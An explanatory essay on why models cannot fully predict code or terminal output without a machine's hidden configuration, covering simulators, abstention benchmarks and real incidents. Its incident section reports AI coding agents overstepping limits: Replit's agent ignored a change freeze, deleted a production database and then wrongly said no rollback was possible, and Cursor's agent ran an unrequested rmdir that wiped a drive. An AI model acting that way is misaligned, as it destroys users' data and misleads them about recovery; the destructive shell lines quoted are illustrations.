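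The closest experiment tested agents that use software tools, such as databases and document editors, rather than terminals. Researchers trained an agent in a simulation and then tested it on real tools. After training in an ordinary simulation, the agent's score fell slightly on the Tool Decathlon benchmark, from 32.4 to 31.5, and rose on the MCPMark benchmark, from 21.5 to 24.6. When the simulator was given more detailed instructions, the scores were 36.1 and 33.8. The researchers concluded that the ordinary simulation lacked the grounding to produce faithful responses.

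An agent may have improved because the detailed simulation was more accurate, because it was more demanding, or both. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations because the prompts for the detailed version combined several changes. They described the tools and summarized the permissions and the hidden contents of databases, but they also told the simulator to inject errors and hold back partial results so that the agent would have to work harder. The team itself credits such deliberate difficulties with exposing an agent's weaknesses.

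The agent's later success with real tools is also only indirect evidence of faithfulness, which is whether simulated outputs match real ones. A direct test would keep the model and the steps the same, remove some or all of the initial state, and count exact matches on outputs that depend on the removed facts. For now, it is reasonable to infer from how prediction works and from the team's experience that a detailed initial state is important, but there is little direct measurement to support this.

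### Which parts of an output vary between machines

A terminal's output is usually only partly predictable. *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models* (Ragsdale and Boppana, 2026) presents a way to separate the predictable parts from the unpredictable ones. Ragsdale and Boppana collected 18.7 million outputs from the shell, the program that reads and runs commands in a terminal. The machines were built on 25 file systems, with three Linux kernels, different amounts of memory and disk space, and both ordinary and administrator accounts.

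They grouped outputs of the same command, ignoring differences in file paths, and kept successful runs apart from failed ones. For each group of at least 32 outputs, a program extracted a template, the pieces of text that occur in every output in the same order. Whatever lies between the pieces is a gap. One of their examples is this command, which prints a file's size in bytes:

`stat --printf="size=%s\n" ./a.txt`

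One machine prints `size=128` followed by a line break. The program first treats that entire output as the template. If the next machine prints `size=1280`, the digits 128 stay in the template because they happen to occur in both outputs. If a third machine then prints `size=4096`, the program drops those digits, leaving `size=` and the line break with a gap between them for the number.

The fixed part of the output, `size=`, comes from the text of the command, and the number comes from the file. In the formula, p determines the fixed part and c determines the number, unless the question or the session has already shown the file. A model that has never seen the machine can therefore write most of this output correctly but have no basis for the number, which is what the user wanted to know.

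Similarity scores make a prediction with the right format but the wrong value look better than it is. Ragsdale and Boppana count the characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the prediction into the real output, divide by the length of the longer text, and subtract the result from 1. If a model predicts `size=340` and all three digits are wrong, the similarity is still 1 − 3/9, or 0.67, because the output has nine characters, counting the line break.

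The results show the same effect on a larger scale. For outputs in which the template covers more than 75% of the text but not all of it, average similarity was 0.95 for the whole output and 0.80 for the gaps alone. (Both figures assume that the model receives the best-fitting template.) Similarity within the gaps also fell as they grew longer:

| Characters in the gaps | Similarity within the gaps |
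|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 0.86 |
| 17 to 64 | 0.77 |
| 65 to 256 | 0.70 |
| more than 256 | 0.51 |

These figures are high for text that varies between machines, but Ragsdale and Boppana trained each of their small models (60 to 600 million parameters) on a million examples from the machine it was to imitate. The machine's kernel version and many of its file names would have appeared in training many times. They also gave GPT-4o-mini a written description of the machine, including its kernel, environment variables and a list of files with their sizes. Its average similarity over whole outputs was 0.49, against 0.79 for the trained models without templates. GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly weak model, so the difference doesn't show how much a description would help a current one.

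Some gaps can be filled without knowing the hidden configuration, because they contain a file name that the user typed in the command or text that never varies but that the program failed to keep in the template. The fixed text, however, can depend on the state of the machine. If `a.txt` doesn't exist, the command prints an error message without `size=` in it. Successful and failed runs have separate templates, so choosing one requires knowing or guessing whether the file exists. In the study, a separate model used only the command to choose a compatible template, or correctly choose none, for 94.2% of commands, again after training on the target machine.

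### Output for some machine and output for this machine

Ragsdale and Boppana accept output that is merely similar because they want to build honeypots, which are decoy computers that let defenders watch what intruders do. A language model can simulate the computer without running anything an intruder types. Since there is no real machine for the output to match, the version numbers and file sizes only have to be plausible and consistent with one another.

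*ReconPotBench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests decoys by comparing their simulated outputs with recordings of 1,032 three-command sequences run on a real Linux computer. An output counts as authentic if it fits the meaning of the command, gives the right type of information and has the form of terminal output, even if its text differs from the recording. A separate score measures whether details such as network addresses stay the same across the three commands. Language models produced more authentic output than Cowrie, an older decoy program that relies on prepared responses, but Cowrie's outputs contradicted each other less often.

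A made-up machine can also be good enough for training. The Qwen Team trained agents to search the web in invented worlds, where a simulator wrote every page and every fact. After this training, the smaller agent's score on a benchmark of real web searches rose from 34.0 to 50.3. A comparable agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same early stretch of training. The agent in the invented world was learning how to search, and that skill carried over to the real web. The false facts also had an advantage, because the agent could not answer from memory.

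A decoy only needs every output in the session to equal f(p, x, c′) for some believable configuration c′. A verifier, a system that decides whether code may run or be accepted, has a stricter requirement, because c′ must be the configuration of the machine on which the code will run, or at least give the same results there.

A simulated terminal record can be plausible without being accurate, as the team's example of installing PyTorch shows. The installation should succeed with 41 GB of free disk space, but with 2 GB it stops while unpacking. A skilled simulator can write a convincing record of either outcome, with the correct progress bars and the exact wording of the error. Either record would suit a decoy, and an agent could learn something from both. But somebody who wants to know whether the installation will work on a particular computer needs the record that matches its free disk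 space, and they can't tell which one that is from the quality of the writing.

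## Whether models notice a missing fact, and what supplying it achieves

A model that hasn't been given the NumPy version can ask for it or give both results, but only if it notices that the version matters and withholds the single answer the user requested. Two benchmarks from 2025 test whether models withhold an answer when a question lacks a necessary fact. Their questions come mostly from mathematics, logic, medicine and everyday life, not from programming.

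### Questions that lack a necessary fact

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example gives a dog's prescription as 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. A reply counts as abstaining if it avoids a direct answer, for example by pointing out what is missing or expressing uncertainty. Replying that the sum is 300 under NumPy 1 and 44 under NumPy 2 would probably count too.

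For mathematics and science, the researchers copied ordinary test questions and removed the text before the final question from each copy. A good model should answer the original and abstain on the copy. A small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, agreeing with human labels on 88% of a sample.

Models abstained almost every time on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions. They seldom abstained when they should have answered, so the main problem was unjustified answers. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at judging when to abstain. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average.

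Some of the questions had answers that changed after the models' knowledge cutoff, as the time in Edmonton did after Alberta's new law. Models that were more accurate on the answerable questions tended to abstain less on these. A more capable model may therefore be more likely to give the old answer without a warning.

### Reasoning training made abstention worse

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether reasoning in writing helps a model discover that a fact is missing by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which their developers had built them. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects that their reasoning training had targeted. In many cases, the model invented the missing information and then calculated correctly from it.

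Raising the reasoning budget of one of these models from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but abstention stayed the same on one set of problems and fell on another. More reasoning effort had mixed effects for OpenAI's o1.

The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to express this by abstaining. If so, the failure is often in reporting the doubt, and an instruction might help. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain made both kinds of model abstain more, with little increase in unnecessary abstention, though they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

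Their explanation is that the reward in reasoning training favours definite answers. This fits the proof by Kalai and colleagues that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading. Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training, provides further evidence. Abstention fell after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check. But for questions with missing context, it had already dropped sharply in the first stage, when the models learned from example conversations. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those examples included too few such questions.

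The two reasoning models are small by current standards, and all the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the 24% figure is not an estimate for the systems of late 2026. Developers who train mainly on questions with one checkable answer would still have reason to test for the same effect.

### Finding the right question to ask

Noticing that something is missing is less useful if the model then asks for the wrong thing. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested whether models can choose the right question. In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many she has now. With x₀ for the eggs at the start and x₁ for those she ate, the answer is

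y = x₀ − x₁, where x₁ = 1

A model should ask for x₀, not x₁, which the problem already gives. In every QuestBench problem, supplying one missing value determines the answer, and the model chooses its question from a list. The NumPy line has the same structure under default settings, with the version number as the missing value.

The benchmark's planning problems most resemble a computer whose state is partly unknown. The model must rearrange blocks in as few moves as possible, but the description leaves out part of their starting arrangement. It has to choose the one observation that would determine which plan is shortest.

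The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose a correct question more than 80% of the time in school mathematics, but less than half the time in logic and planning. Part of this gap may come from the number of options, which averages about 4 in mathematics, 38 in logic and 46 in planning. But the models also chose wrong questions for problems they could solve once given the missing value. In the planning problems, they rarely chose "not sure" when it was an option.

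Li and colleagues point out that these scores are an upper limit for problems with several missing values, because any such problem becomes a problem with one missing value once the model has asked all but one of the necessary questions. Predicting the output of the program that prints a NumPy sum and a sorted word requires two facts, the NumPy version and the language setting, so a model would have to choose two questions correctly.

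### Why code may be harder

Nothing in `np.uint8(100) + 200` shows that the result depends on the NumPy version, whereas the words "per kilogram" in the dog's prescription show that the weight matters. A model that knows only the NumPy 1 rule therefore has no reason to abstain, however well it handles the prescription. A model that has learned both rules must still recall the change without a cue, and the version benchmarks showed that models often fail to recall such changes even when the prompt states the version.

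The experiment proposed earlier for output prediction could also measure whether a model notices that the version is missing. It would record whether the model gives a single number when the prompt contains only the code, and the controls would reveal a model that asks for the version every time. Adding the sentence "NumPy changed this rule in version 2.0" to some of the prompts would distinguish models that don't know about the change from models that know but give a single number anyway.

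### Building a description from recorded sessions

Instead of relying on the model to notice missing facts, one can supply them in advance. If outsiders can't inspect a system, recordings of earlier sessions may be the only source of these facts. Long and colleagues built their simulator for household games, mentioned earlier, with Trace2Env, a general method that uses such recordings without training the model.

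Before any simulation starts, a language model turns the recordings into what Long and colleagues call a worldbook. It pairs each command with its result, notes what changed, and leaves out effects that it cannot attribute to a single command. It then proposes general rules, for example about what the terminal displays when a command continues over several lines. In a separate pass, the model looks for recorded cases that contradict each rule and withdraws or narrows the rules that fail. The worldbook also keeps the original outputs and links each rule to the sessions that support it.

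The worldbook stays fixed during a simulation, while two other records grow with the session. One holds what is currently true, such as the contents of `report.txt`, and the other holds every earlier command and output. If the user types `cat report.txt`, the worldbook shows how `cat` displays a file, but the file's contents must come from the current session.

To keep facts from leaking between sessions, the program labels every worldbook entry it retrieves. An entry counts as supporting evidence if, for example, it shares file names with the current session. In other entries, the program hides file names and values it recognizes as belonging to another session, and the model uses the rest mainly as a guide to format. The model then proposes an output and a list of changes to the state. The program tests the changes on a copy of the state and discards them if they break the recorded constraints.

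Missing facts count as unknown, so the instructions forbid the model to predict "command not found" just because its record doesn't list a program. The model should instead predict what an ordinary machine set up for the task would print. This means guessing the most common configuration, so the accuracy ceiling still applies to those outputs.

Long and colleagues tested Trace2Env on terminals and six other environments with two models, using AgentWorldBench's scoring method. For factuality, on a scale from 0 to 100, the results were:

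| Environment | GPT-5.6 Sol, plain prompt | With Trace2Env | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, plain prompt | With Trace2Env |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 41.7 | 50.5 | 44.9 | 48.9 |
| Software engineering | 57.8 | 61.9 | 55.2 | 61.2 |
| Android phone | 47.9 | 51.6 | 41.5 | 51.0 |
| Web pages | 37.6 | 43.6 | 34.0 | 41.2 |
| Dietary profiles | 70.5 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 80.8 |
| Online shop | 64.6 | 78.3 | 64.6 | 78.6 |
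| Employee benefits | 82.2 | 96.1 | 84.4 | 96.1 |

The judge's factuality ratings rose in every case. The largest gains came in the last three environments, where every task starts with its own database. Since the recordings came from different tasks, Trace2Env probably helped there more by showing how the tools respond (f in the formula) than by supplying particular database entries.

The terminal results suggest how much a model can gain from facts about a specific machine. For 42 of the 354 test steps, the worldbook included a recording of the same task, presumably on a machine with much the same files and packages. On those steps, the worldbook raised GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score by about 18 points, compared with 4 points on the other 312. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 13 points on the 42 steps and less than 1 point on the rest. The group of 42 is small. A recording of the same task also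 shows suitable commands, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of configuration alone.

In one terminal session, the user installed pandas, a library for tables of data. Trace2Env had stored the list of packages added by an earlier installation, which included NumPy 2.4.2. A recording from another task showed that installing pandas could also add two smaller packages, `python-dateutil` and `six`. Using both records, the simulator correctly predicted all three packages and their versions, while the plain prompt produced only pandas, with the wrong version. The stored NumPy version would also be enough to answer the running example for that machine.

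Over longer sessions, the gain was smaller in SciWorld, a text game about science experiments, than in the household game. An agent working directly in SciWorld completed 85% of its tasks. When Long and colleagues took actions from a simulation and replayed them in the real game, 45% of the tasks succeeded with a plainly prompted simulator and 60% with Trace2Env. The agent had completed 87.5% of the tasks inside the Trace2Env simulation, so the simulation still overstated success in the real game.

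### Supplying a complete package list

The instructions to the predictor in *MLE-World* state that the list of installed packages is complete, so a program can't import a library that isn't on it. This lets the model predict an import error with confidence, which it couldn't do if it treated missing packages as unknown. But the prediction then depends on the list really being complete.

The predictor is a 4-billion-parameter model that its developers trained on about 497,000 programs they had run. On 1,700 new programs, its predicted output matched the real one 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model without this training. Two outputs match if they report essentially the same cause of failure or, for successful runs, usually if their main scores are within 15% of each other.

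Both models received the package list, so the 37-point gap measures the effect of the small model's training rather than the value of the list. All 1,700 programs addressed 17 tasks that also appeared in the training data. On three tasks that the developers had left out, the small model scored 53.3% and DeepSeek 42.1%, a lead of only 11 points. The training had probably taught the small model general rules about code, and also facts about the 17 tasks' data files that the overview in the prompt leaves out.

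The model's mistakes follow a pattern consistent with hidden configuration. It identified every syntax error, which can be seen in the code. It was weakest on programs that ran out of time, matching the output in only 46% of cases. Running time depends partly on the hardware, which the prompt doesn't describe. While cleaning the training data, the developers found programs that had finished in one run and timed out in another. The prompt doesn't determine the outcome of such a program, so no model can predict it correctly every time.

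*MLE-World* also includes a way to handle doubtful predictions. The model first writes the type of error it predicts, or that it predicts none, and the probability of that choice serves as a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, a search program runs the code. It also runs any program that seems to set a new record, but never one for which the model predicts a timeout. In 12-hour searches for better programs, this rule cut running time by 30% to 40%, and the quality of the final programs stayed about the same.

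### Querying the machine before predicting

If the machine is accessible, a model or its user can look up the configuration and then predict. The following command prints the installed NumPy version:

`python -c "from importlib.metadata import version; print(version('numpy'))"`

The command reads NumPy's version from the package's records without loading NumPy, so none of NumPy's code runs. Similar commands list all packages, show the language setting or report free disk space. They change almost nothing on the machine. Printing every environment variable is riskier, because some hold passwords, which would then be in the prompt.

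Trace2Env looks similar because its model makes several lookups before each prediction, but these go to the worldbook and the session's records, never to the real machine. With these lookups, a prediction by GPT-5.6 Sol on terminals took about 38 seconds and cost $0.19, compared with 26 seconds and about $0.04 for a plain prompt. Reading one version number from a real machine usually takes a second or less.

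For a single harmless line, a query makes little sense, because running `np.uint8(100) + 200` takes no longer than asking for the version and gives the answer directly. Querying becomes worthwhile when the code is slow or dangerous, or when one query serves many predictions. Let Q be the time for the query, P the time for one prediction and R the time to run one program. For n programs on the same machine,

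querying and predicting takes Q + nP, and running takes nR.

As a rough illustration, assume that a query takes 1 second and each prediction takes 26 seconds. In *MLE-World*, programs that the model predicted would succeed ran for a median of 115 seconds. Running twenty of these one after another would take about 38 minutes, while one query and twenty predictions would take about 9. Programs that the model predicted would crash ran for a median of only 3 seconds, so running twenty of them would take one minute, while predicting them would still take about 9. A small specialized predictor would reduce the prediction time, but very short programs will usually still be faster to run than to predict.

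Time aside, a run gives the actual output on that machine, whereas a query only removes one reason for a wrong prediction. The gains from documentation in GitChameleon 2.0 showed that a model given the version may still not know the rule that applies to it. If the code might delete files, however, the user wants to avoid the run itself, so the time saved is irrelevant.

The model must also choose its queries, a skill that QuestBench found weak. It can partly avoid the choice by requesting a full package list. In *MLE-World*, the median prompt contained the whole program, the package list and the data overview in 3,421 tokens, which is short for a current model.

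### When the description is incomplete, outdated or from another machine

A longer list of facts helps, but nobody can list everything that might matter. A package list, for example, omits environment variables such as `NPY_PROMOTION_STATE`, which can change the NumPy sum. Other programs depend on a file's contents, the processor model or a remote server's reply. Reading the program reveals some of these dependencies, but a library may read settings that do not appear in the program.

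In the earlier example with ten independent settings, the accuracy ceiling was about 35%. Supplying five of the settings raises it to 59%, and supplying nine raises it to 90%. Even with only one setting missing, at least one prediction in ten is wrong on average, and the user gets no signal that the setting is missing.

A description can also be correct when someone writes it and wrong when the code runs. Suppose a machine has NumPy 1.26 on Monday and an automatic update installs version 2.2 on Tuesday night. On Wednesday the model still predicts 300 from Monday's list, but the program prints 44. Free disk space can change within seconds. The program may also change the configuration itself, for example by upgrading a package and then starting a second script. The pandas prediction in Trace2Env has the same problem. An install command that names no version normally fetches the newest suitable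 release, so an old recording will give the wrong number once a newer release is out.

Finally, the query may describe a different environment from the one in which the code runs. A developer might list the packages on a laptop and then send the program to a server. This can also happen on a single computer, which often has several Python installations, each with its own packages. Scheduled jobs are another common case, because they may start without the language setting that the user has in the terminal. A query typed by hand then shows American English, which would put "apple" before "Zebra", but the nightly job sorts by byte value and puts "Zebra" first.

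A wrong description of the configuration can do more harm than no description. A cautious model might give both results for the NumPy line if the prompt doesn't give the version. If the prompt specifies NumPy 1.26, the same model has good reason to answer 300 without a caveat, which will be wrong on every server with NumPy 2.

One remedy is to move the check into the program. If the prediction assumes NumPy 1.26.4, the first lines can compare the installed version with that number and stop the program if they differ. The check then happens on the machine that runs the program, at the time it runs, and a mismatch produces a visible error instead of an unexpected 44. This works only for facts that someone thought to check, and only if the person who wants the prediction is allowed to edit the code.

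## Recorded failures caused by facts nobody had checked

People predicted what code would do on machines they had not inspected long before language models existed, and some of the resulting losses are recorded in detail. Of the four cases below, two involve a wrong assumption made by programmers and technicians, and two involve one made by an AI agent.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its systems traded out of control for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings and, according to an SEC press release (2013), paid $12 million to settle.

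The program involved was an order router, which takes a customer's "parent" order and sends one or more "child" orders to the market to fill it. Knight had written new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that morning. To switch the new code on, it reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated an old function named Power Peg. In outline, the two versions of the router differed like this:

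```
new code:  if flag == yes: run_retail_program(order)
old code:  if flag == yes: run_power_peg(order)
```

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg was designed to stop when a running count of executed shares showed that a parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was full.

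A technician installed the new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. When the market opened, the seven handled flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, 212 parent orders triggered Power Peg, and the router sent millions of child orders that led to 4 million trades.

The router's version on each receiving server was part of the configuration for the systems that sent it orders, much like an installed library. Anyone who had read the new code would have predicted that a flagged order would go through normally. That prediction was wrong for every order that reached the eighth server, which was one order in eight if the servers received equal shares.

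Knight's staff then made a second wrong prediction. The router was still trading while they searched for the fault. They removed the new code from the seven good servers, presumably because they suspected it. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg as well.

Comparing the code on all eight servers would have revealed the problem, and the SEC concluded that a written rule requiring a "simple double-check" could have prevented the loss. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system also sent staff 97 e-mails pointing to the problem, with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

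The missed eighth server explains why the trading started. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no firm-wide limit that stopped trading automatically. With both, the wrong assumption about the server might have cost far less.

### An empty variable in Steam for Linux

Steam is the program through which the company Valve sells and runs computer games. In January 2015 its Linux version contained a script with these two lines, some distance apart:

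```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line finds the folder that contains the script. `$0` holds the name or path used to start the script, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it. `cd` then enters the resulting folder, and `echo $PWD` outputs its full path, which the script stores in `STEAMROOT`. If `cd` fails, the shell skips `echo`, and the script continues with `STEAMROOT` empty.

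The second line deletes everything in the folder named by `STEAMROOT` without asking for confirmation. The variable was supposed to hold a path like `/home/ana/.local/share/Steam`. When it is empty, the command becomes `rm -rf "/"*`, which tries to delete everything on the computer.

In a report reproduced in Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened*, a user named keyvin described moving the Steam folder to another drive and leaving a link in its old place. Steam failed to start, crashed, and reinstalled itself on the next attempt. By then it had deleted every file that belonged to keyvin's account, including those on an attached 3-terabyte backup drive. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* (2015) points out that the operating system's own files normally survive, because an ordinary account has no permission to delete them.

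Nobody seems to have established exactly why `cd` failed on that computer. Virtual Curiosities suggests that `${0%/*}` becomes an empty string when the script name has no slash, but the shell actually leaves such a name unchanged. If someone types `bash steam.sh`, the script tries to enter `steam.sh`, which is a file, not a folder, so `cd` fails and the variable is still empty. It is unclear whether anything like this happened to keyvin. According to TechRadar's *Valve investigating Steam bug that could evaporate your entire hard drive*, Valve said that the bug had affected a "handful of users" and that it could not reproduce it. One would expect both if the trigger was a rare configuration that Valve's own machines didn't have.

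Whoever wrote the script had noticed the danger, since the comment "Scary!" appears directly above the deletion (GamingOnLinux, 2015). But the script did not test the variable `STEAMROOT`. A reader of the site quotes a test from Valve's beta version, which deletes nothing if `STEAMROOT` is empty. Another reader wanted the script to confirm that the variable names a real folder.

Neither test would help if `STEAMROOT` named a real folder with other people's files in it. Steam's Windows uninstaller had a similar problem, because it deleted the whole folder where Steam was installed without checking what else was in it. Somebody who had installed Steam directly into `C:\Program Files\` could lose other programs too.

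The same discussion includes a mistake about how the commands work, which can be corrected without inspecting keyvin's computer. One reader recommended the option `--preserve-root`, which makes `rm` refuse to delete the top folder `/`. Another replied that it would not help, because the shell first replaces `/*` with a list such as `/bin /boot /dev`, and `rm` will delete those.

### Gemini CLI and the folder that did not exist

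Gemini CLI is a Google tool with which a Gemini model can issue commands in a user's terminal. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying it out, asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new one inside it. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) summarizes his analysis. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files. With invented names, its commands amounted to this:

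```
mkdir new
move a.txt new
move b.txt new
```

The agent acted as if `mkdir` had created the folder, but Gupta could not find it afterwards. On Windows, if `new` doesn't exist, `move a.txt new` renames the file to `new`. Gupta concluded that each file had taken that name and overwritten the previous one, leaving only the last.

Whether two `move` commands destroy a file depends on more than the missing folder:

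| State of the machine | Result of the two `move` commands |
|---|---|
| `new` is a folder | both files are in it |
| no `new`, Command Prompt, overwriting without confirmation | only the contents of `b.txt` survive, under the name `new` |
| no `new`, Command Prompt, confirmation required | the second command waits for an answer |
| no `new`, PowerShell | the second command fails, and both files survive |

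Command Prompt and PowerShell are the two usual Windows shells. In Command Prompt, the environment variable `COPYCMD` partly determines whether confirmation is needed. Gupta's explanation fits only the second row, so checking it requires knowing which shell ran the commands and with what settings.

A commenter in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage quotes his warning that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows tool and had used AI to help write the analysis. The same discussion includes the agent's own, different explanation, which was that a `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and the files had gone to an unknown location. A participant in another discussion, *Another AI fail*, objected that this explanation doesn't make sense. The AI Incident Database entry *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* accordingly uses the word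 "allegedly" for the overwriting.

In all the accounts, the agent assumed the folder existed. Running `dir new` after `mkdir` would have shown whether it did. Whether this was strictly a hidden fact depends on whether `mkdir` displayed an error. If it did, the information was already in the session and the agent misread it, which is a failure of reasoning. If `mkdir` failed silently, the agent could have discovered the missing folder only by checking the disk again.

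### Replit and the rollback that worked

Replit is an online service whose AI agent writes and runs applications. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had been building an app with it for nine days when the agent deleted the app's production database, which held its live data. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* describes the command as a database push, which typically changes the structure of a database to match the code and can delete tables. Analytics India Magazine reports that the agent told Lemkin it had seen an empty database and assumed the push would be safe. That assumption could have been tested by counting the rows in the database that the push would actually change.

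The agent gave this explanation after Lemkin confronted it, and a model's account of its own mistake may be only a plausible story. Two other causes are better established. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, as Fortune (2025) reports, and the agent ignored it. The agent also had access to live data while doing development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible", in a post that LatestLY reproduces, and the company began separating development databases from production ones. The deletion would not have happened if the agent had obeyed the freeze or had no access to live data, whatever it assumed about the database.

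When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent replied without checking that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible. He later tried the rollback, and it worked.

The Stack quotes Replit's quick-start documentation as saying that a rollback also reverts "any database changes". This was strong evidence that the data could be recovered, but the next sentence refers to the "entire development environment", so the passage may not cover production databases. The reliable check was to look for a saved version from before the deletion and try to restore it. The agent's wrong answer didn't delete anything, but a user who believed it might have abandoned recoverable data or started to overwrite it.

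### Permission does not supply the missing fact

Many AI agents can ask the user before they act. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has settings for this, but that some programmers let it decide more on its own to save time. In the Gemini CLI case, the `move` command itself looked harmless, so an approval step would have helped only if Gupta had known or checked whether the folder existed.

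In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reports losing about 200 GB. The user had let the agent run commands without approval and asked it to move a project folder to drive D. The agent moved the folder, then tried to delete the empty one left behind, which the user had not asked it to do. Its command contained nested quotation marks, and Windows ran `rmdir /s /q C:\` instead.

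The agent had gone beyond its task, and nobody reviewed the command. But the outcome also depended on how the shell interpreted the nested quotation marks, which a user asked to approve the command might easily have overlooked. A model can learn in training how Windows generally handles such quotation marks, but the result also depends on which programs pass the command along on a particular computer.

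The agent could also have checked its assumption by leaving out the `/s` option, which makes `rmdir` delete a folder together with everything in it. Without `/s`, `rmdir` removes only empty folders. The agent believed the folder was empty, so it did not need the option, and without it the same misdirected command would have failed with an error.

*CRITICAL BUG*, a report about Google's coding tool Antigravity, attributes the loss of a C drive to both a misread path and a command that ran automatically. If both are right, reviewing the command or displaying the target folder's full path before deleting anything might have prevented the damage.

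### How much the cases prove

These cases show that such failures happen, and some show the mechanism in detail, but the evidence is better for some than for others. A regulator reconstructed the events at Knight almost to the minute. Anyone who reads the two lines in the Steam case can work out what an empty variable does, though the original trigger remains uncertain. The accounts of Gemini CLI and Replit each rest mostly on one user's posts and on explanations the agent generated.

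Errors also spread from one report to the next. Hackaday and Analytics India Magazine both repeated the agent's false claim that Lemkin could not roll back the deletion. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss" when explaining its classification. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), another entry in the monitor, combines the deleted files with a security flaw that allowed data theft. Counts of causes based on such summaries would be unreliable.

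Case reports cannot give a failure rate, because nobody counts the times an unchecked assumption turned out to be true. Ten reported deletions could come from ten thousand risky commands or from ten billion. The Steam script presumably ran on many computers without deleting anything it shouldn't have, and those runs produced no bug reports.

The cases also make checking look easier than it is, because in hindsight we know which fact mattered. Knight had a warning of sorts in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm added a check of the test data to a checklist and changed the system concerned. It did not ask more broadly how its systems might send wrong orders, and the SEC criticized it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand". Ten months later, Knight's systems sent wrong orders because nobody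 had checked the code on one server.

Dramatic losses are also more likely to be recorded. According to the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor collects its incidents automatically from news sources. Journalists have little reason to write about a program that prints a slightly wrong number, which is the kind of error NumPy's new addition rule causes. The owner of a stock-keeping program may not notice the wrong totals for months, and may never trace them to a library update.

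## What the limit means for judging whether code is safe

A verifier could allow code to run if a model predicts that it will finish without doing harm. When the outcome depends on configuration the model has not seen, this rule can approve programs that nobody should run, even if the model predicts as accurately as its information allows.

### The likeliest output and the cost of a mistake

Suppose a clean-up script contains this line, which empties a folder of temporary files:

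`rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR/"*`

On 95% of machines the environment variable `BUILD_DIR` names that folder, and the script is harmless. On the other 5% the variable is empty, so the line tries to delete everything on the computer, as Steam's script did. Let a good run gain 1, for the disk space it frees, and a bad run lose 1,000. (All these numbers are invented.) On a randomly chosen machine, the average value of running the script is

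0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.95 − 50 = −49.05

The script is still most likely to succeed, so a model that predicts success is right on 95% of machines, the highest accuracy possible without seeing the configuration. But a verifier that runs the script based on this prediction loses 49.05 per machine on average, while one that refuses to run it loses nothing. A model that always predicted disaster would lead to a better decision, even though it would be right on only 5% of machines.

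To find the break-even point, let q be the probability of harm, G the gain from a good run and L the loss from a bad one. Running the script is worthwhile on average only if (1 − q)G is greater than qL, which means

q < G / (G + L)

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 1,000, the expected value is positive only if the chance of harm is below 1 in 1,001. In the example, the chance is about 50 times that.

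A probability this small is hard to establish. A model would have to reliably distinguish a 99.8% chance of success from a 99.95% chance. Showing it by experiment, with 95% confidence, would require running the script on about 3,000 randomly chosen machines without a bad result. Looking up `BUILD_DIR` on the machine in question is far easier. A verifier that does so, and refuses when the variable is empty, gains 0.95 on average, so the lookup is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than that.

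### Three meanings of "safe"

Someone who calls the clean-up script safe could be making any of these claims:

| Claim | What has to be true | The clean-up script |
|---|---|---|
| Safe on the usual machine | No harm under the most common configuration | True |
| Safe on this machine | No harm under the configuration of the machine that will run it, at the time it runs | True only if `BUILD_DIR` names the right folder there |
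| Safe on every permitted machine | No harm under any configuration that the rules allow | False, unless the rules require `BUILD_DIR` to name the right folder |

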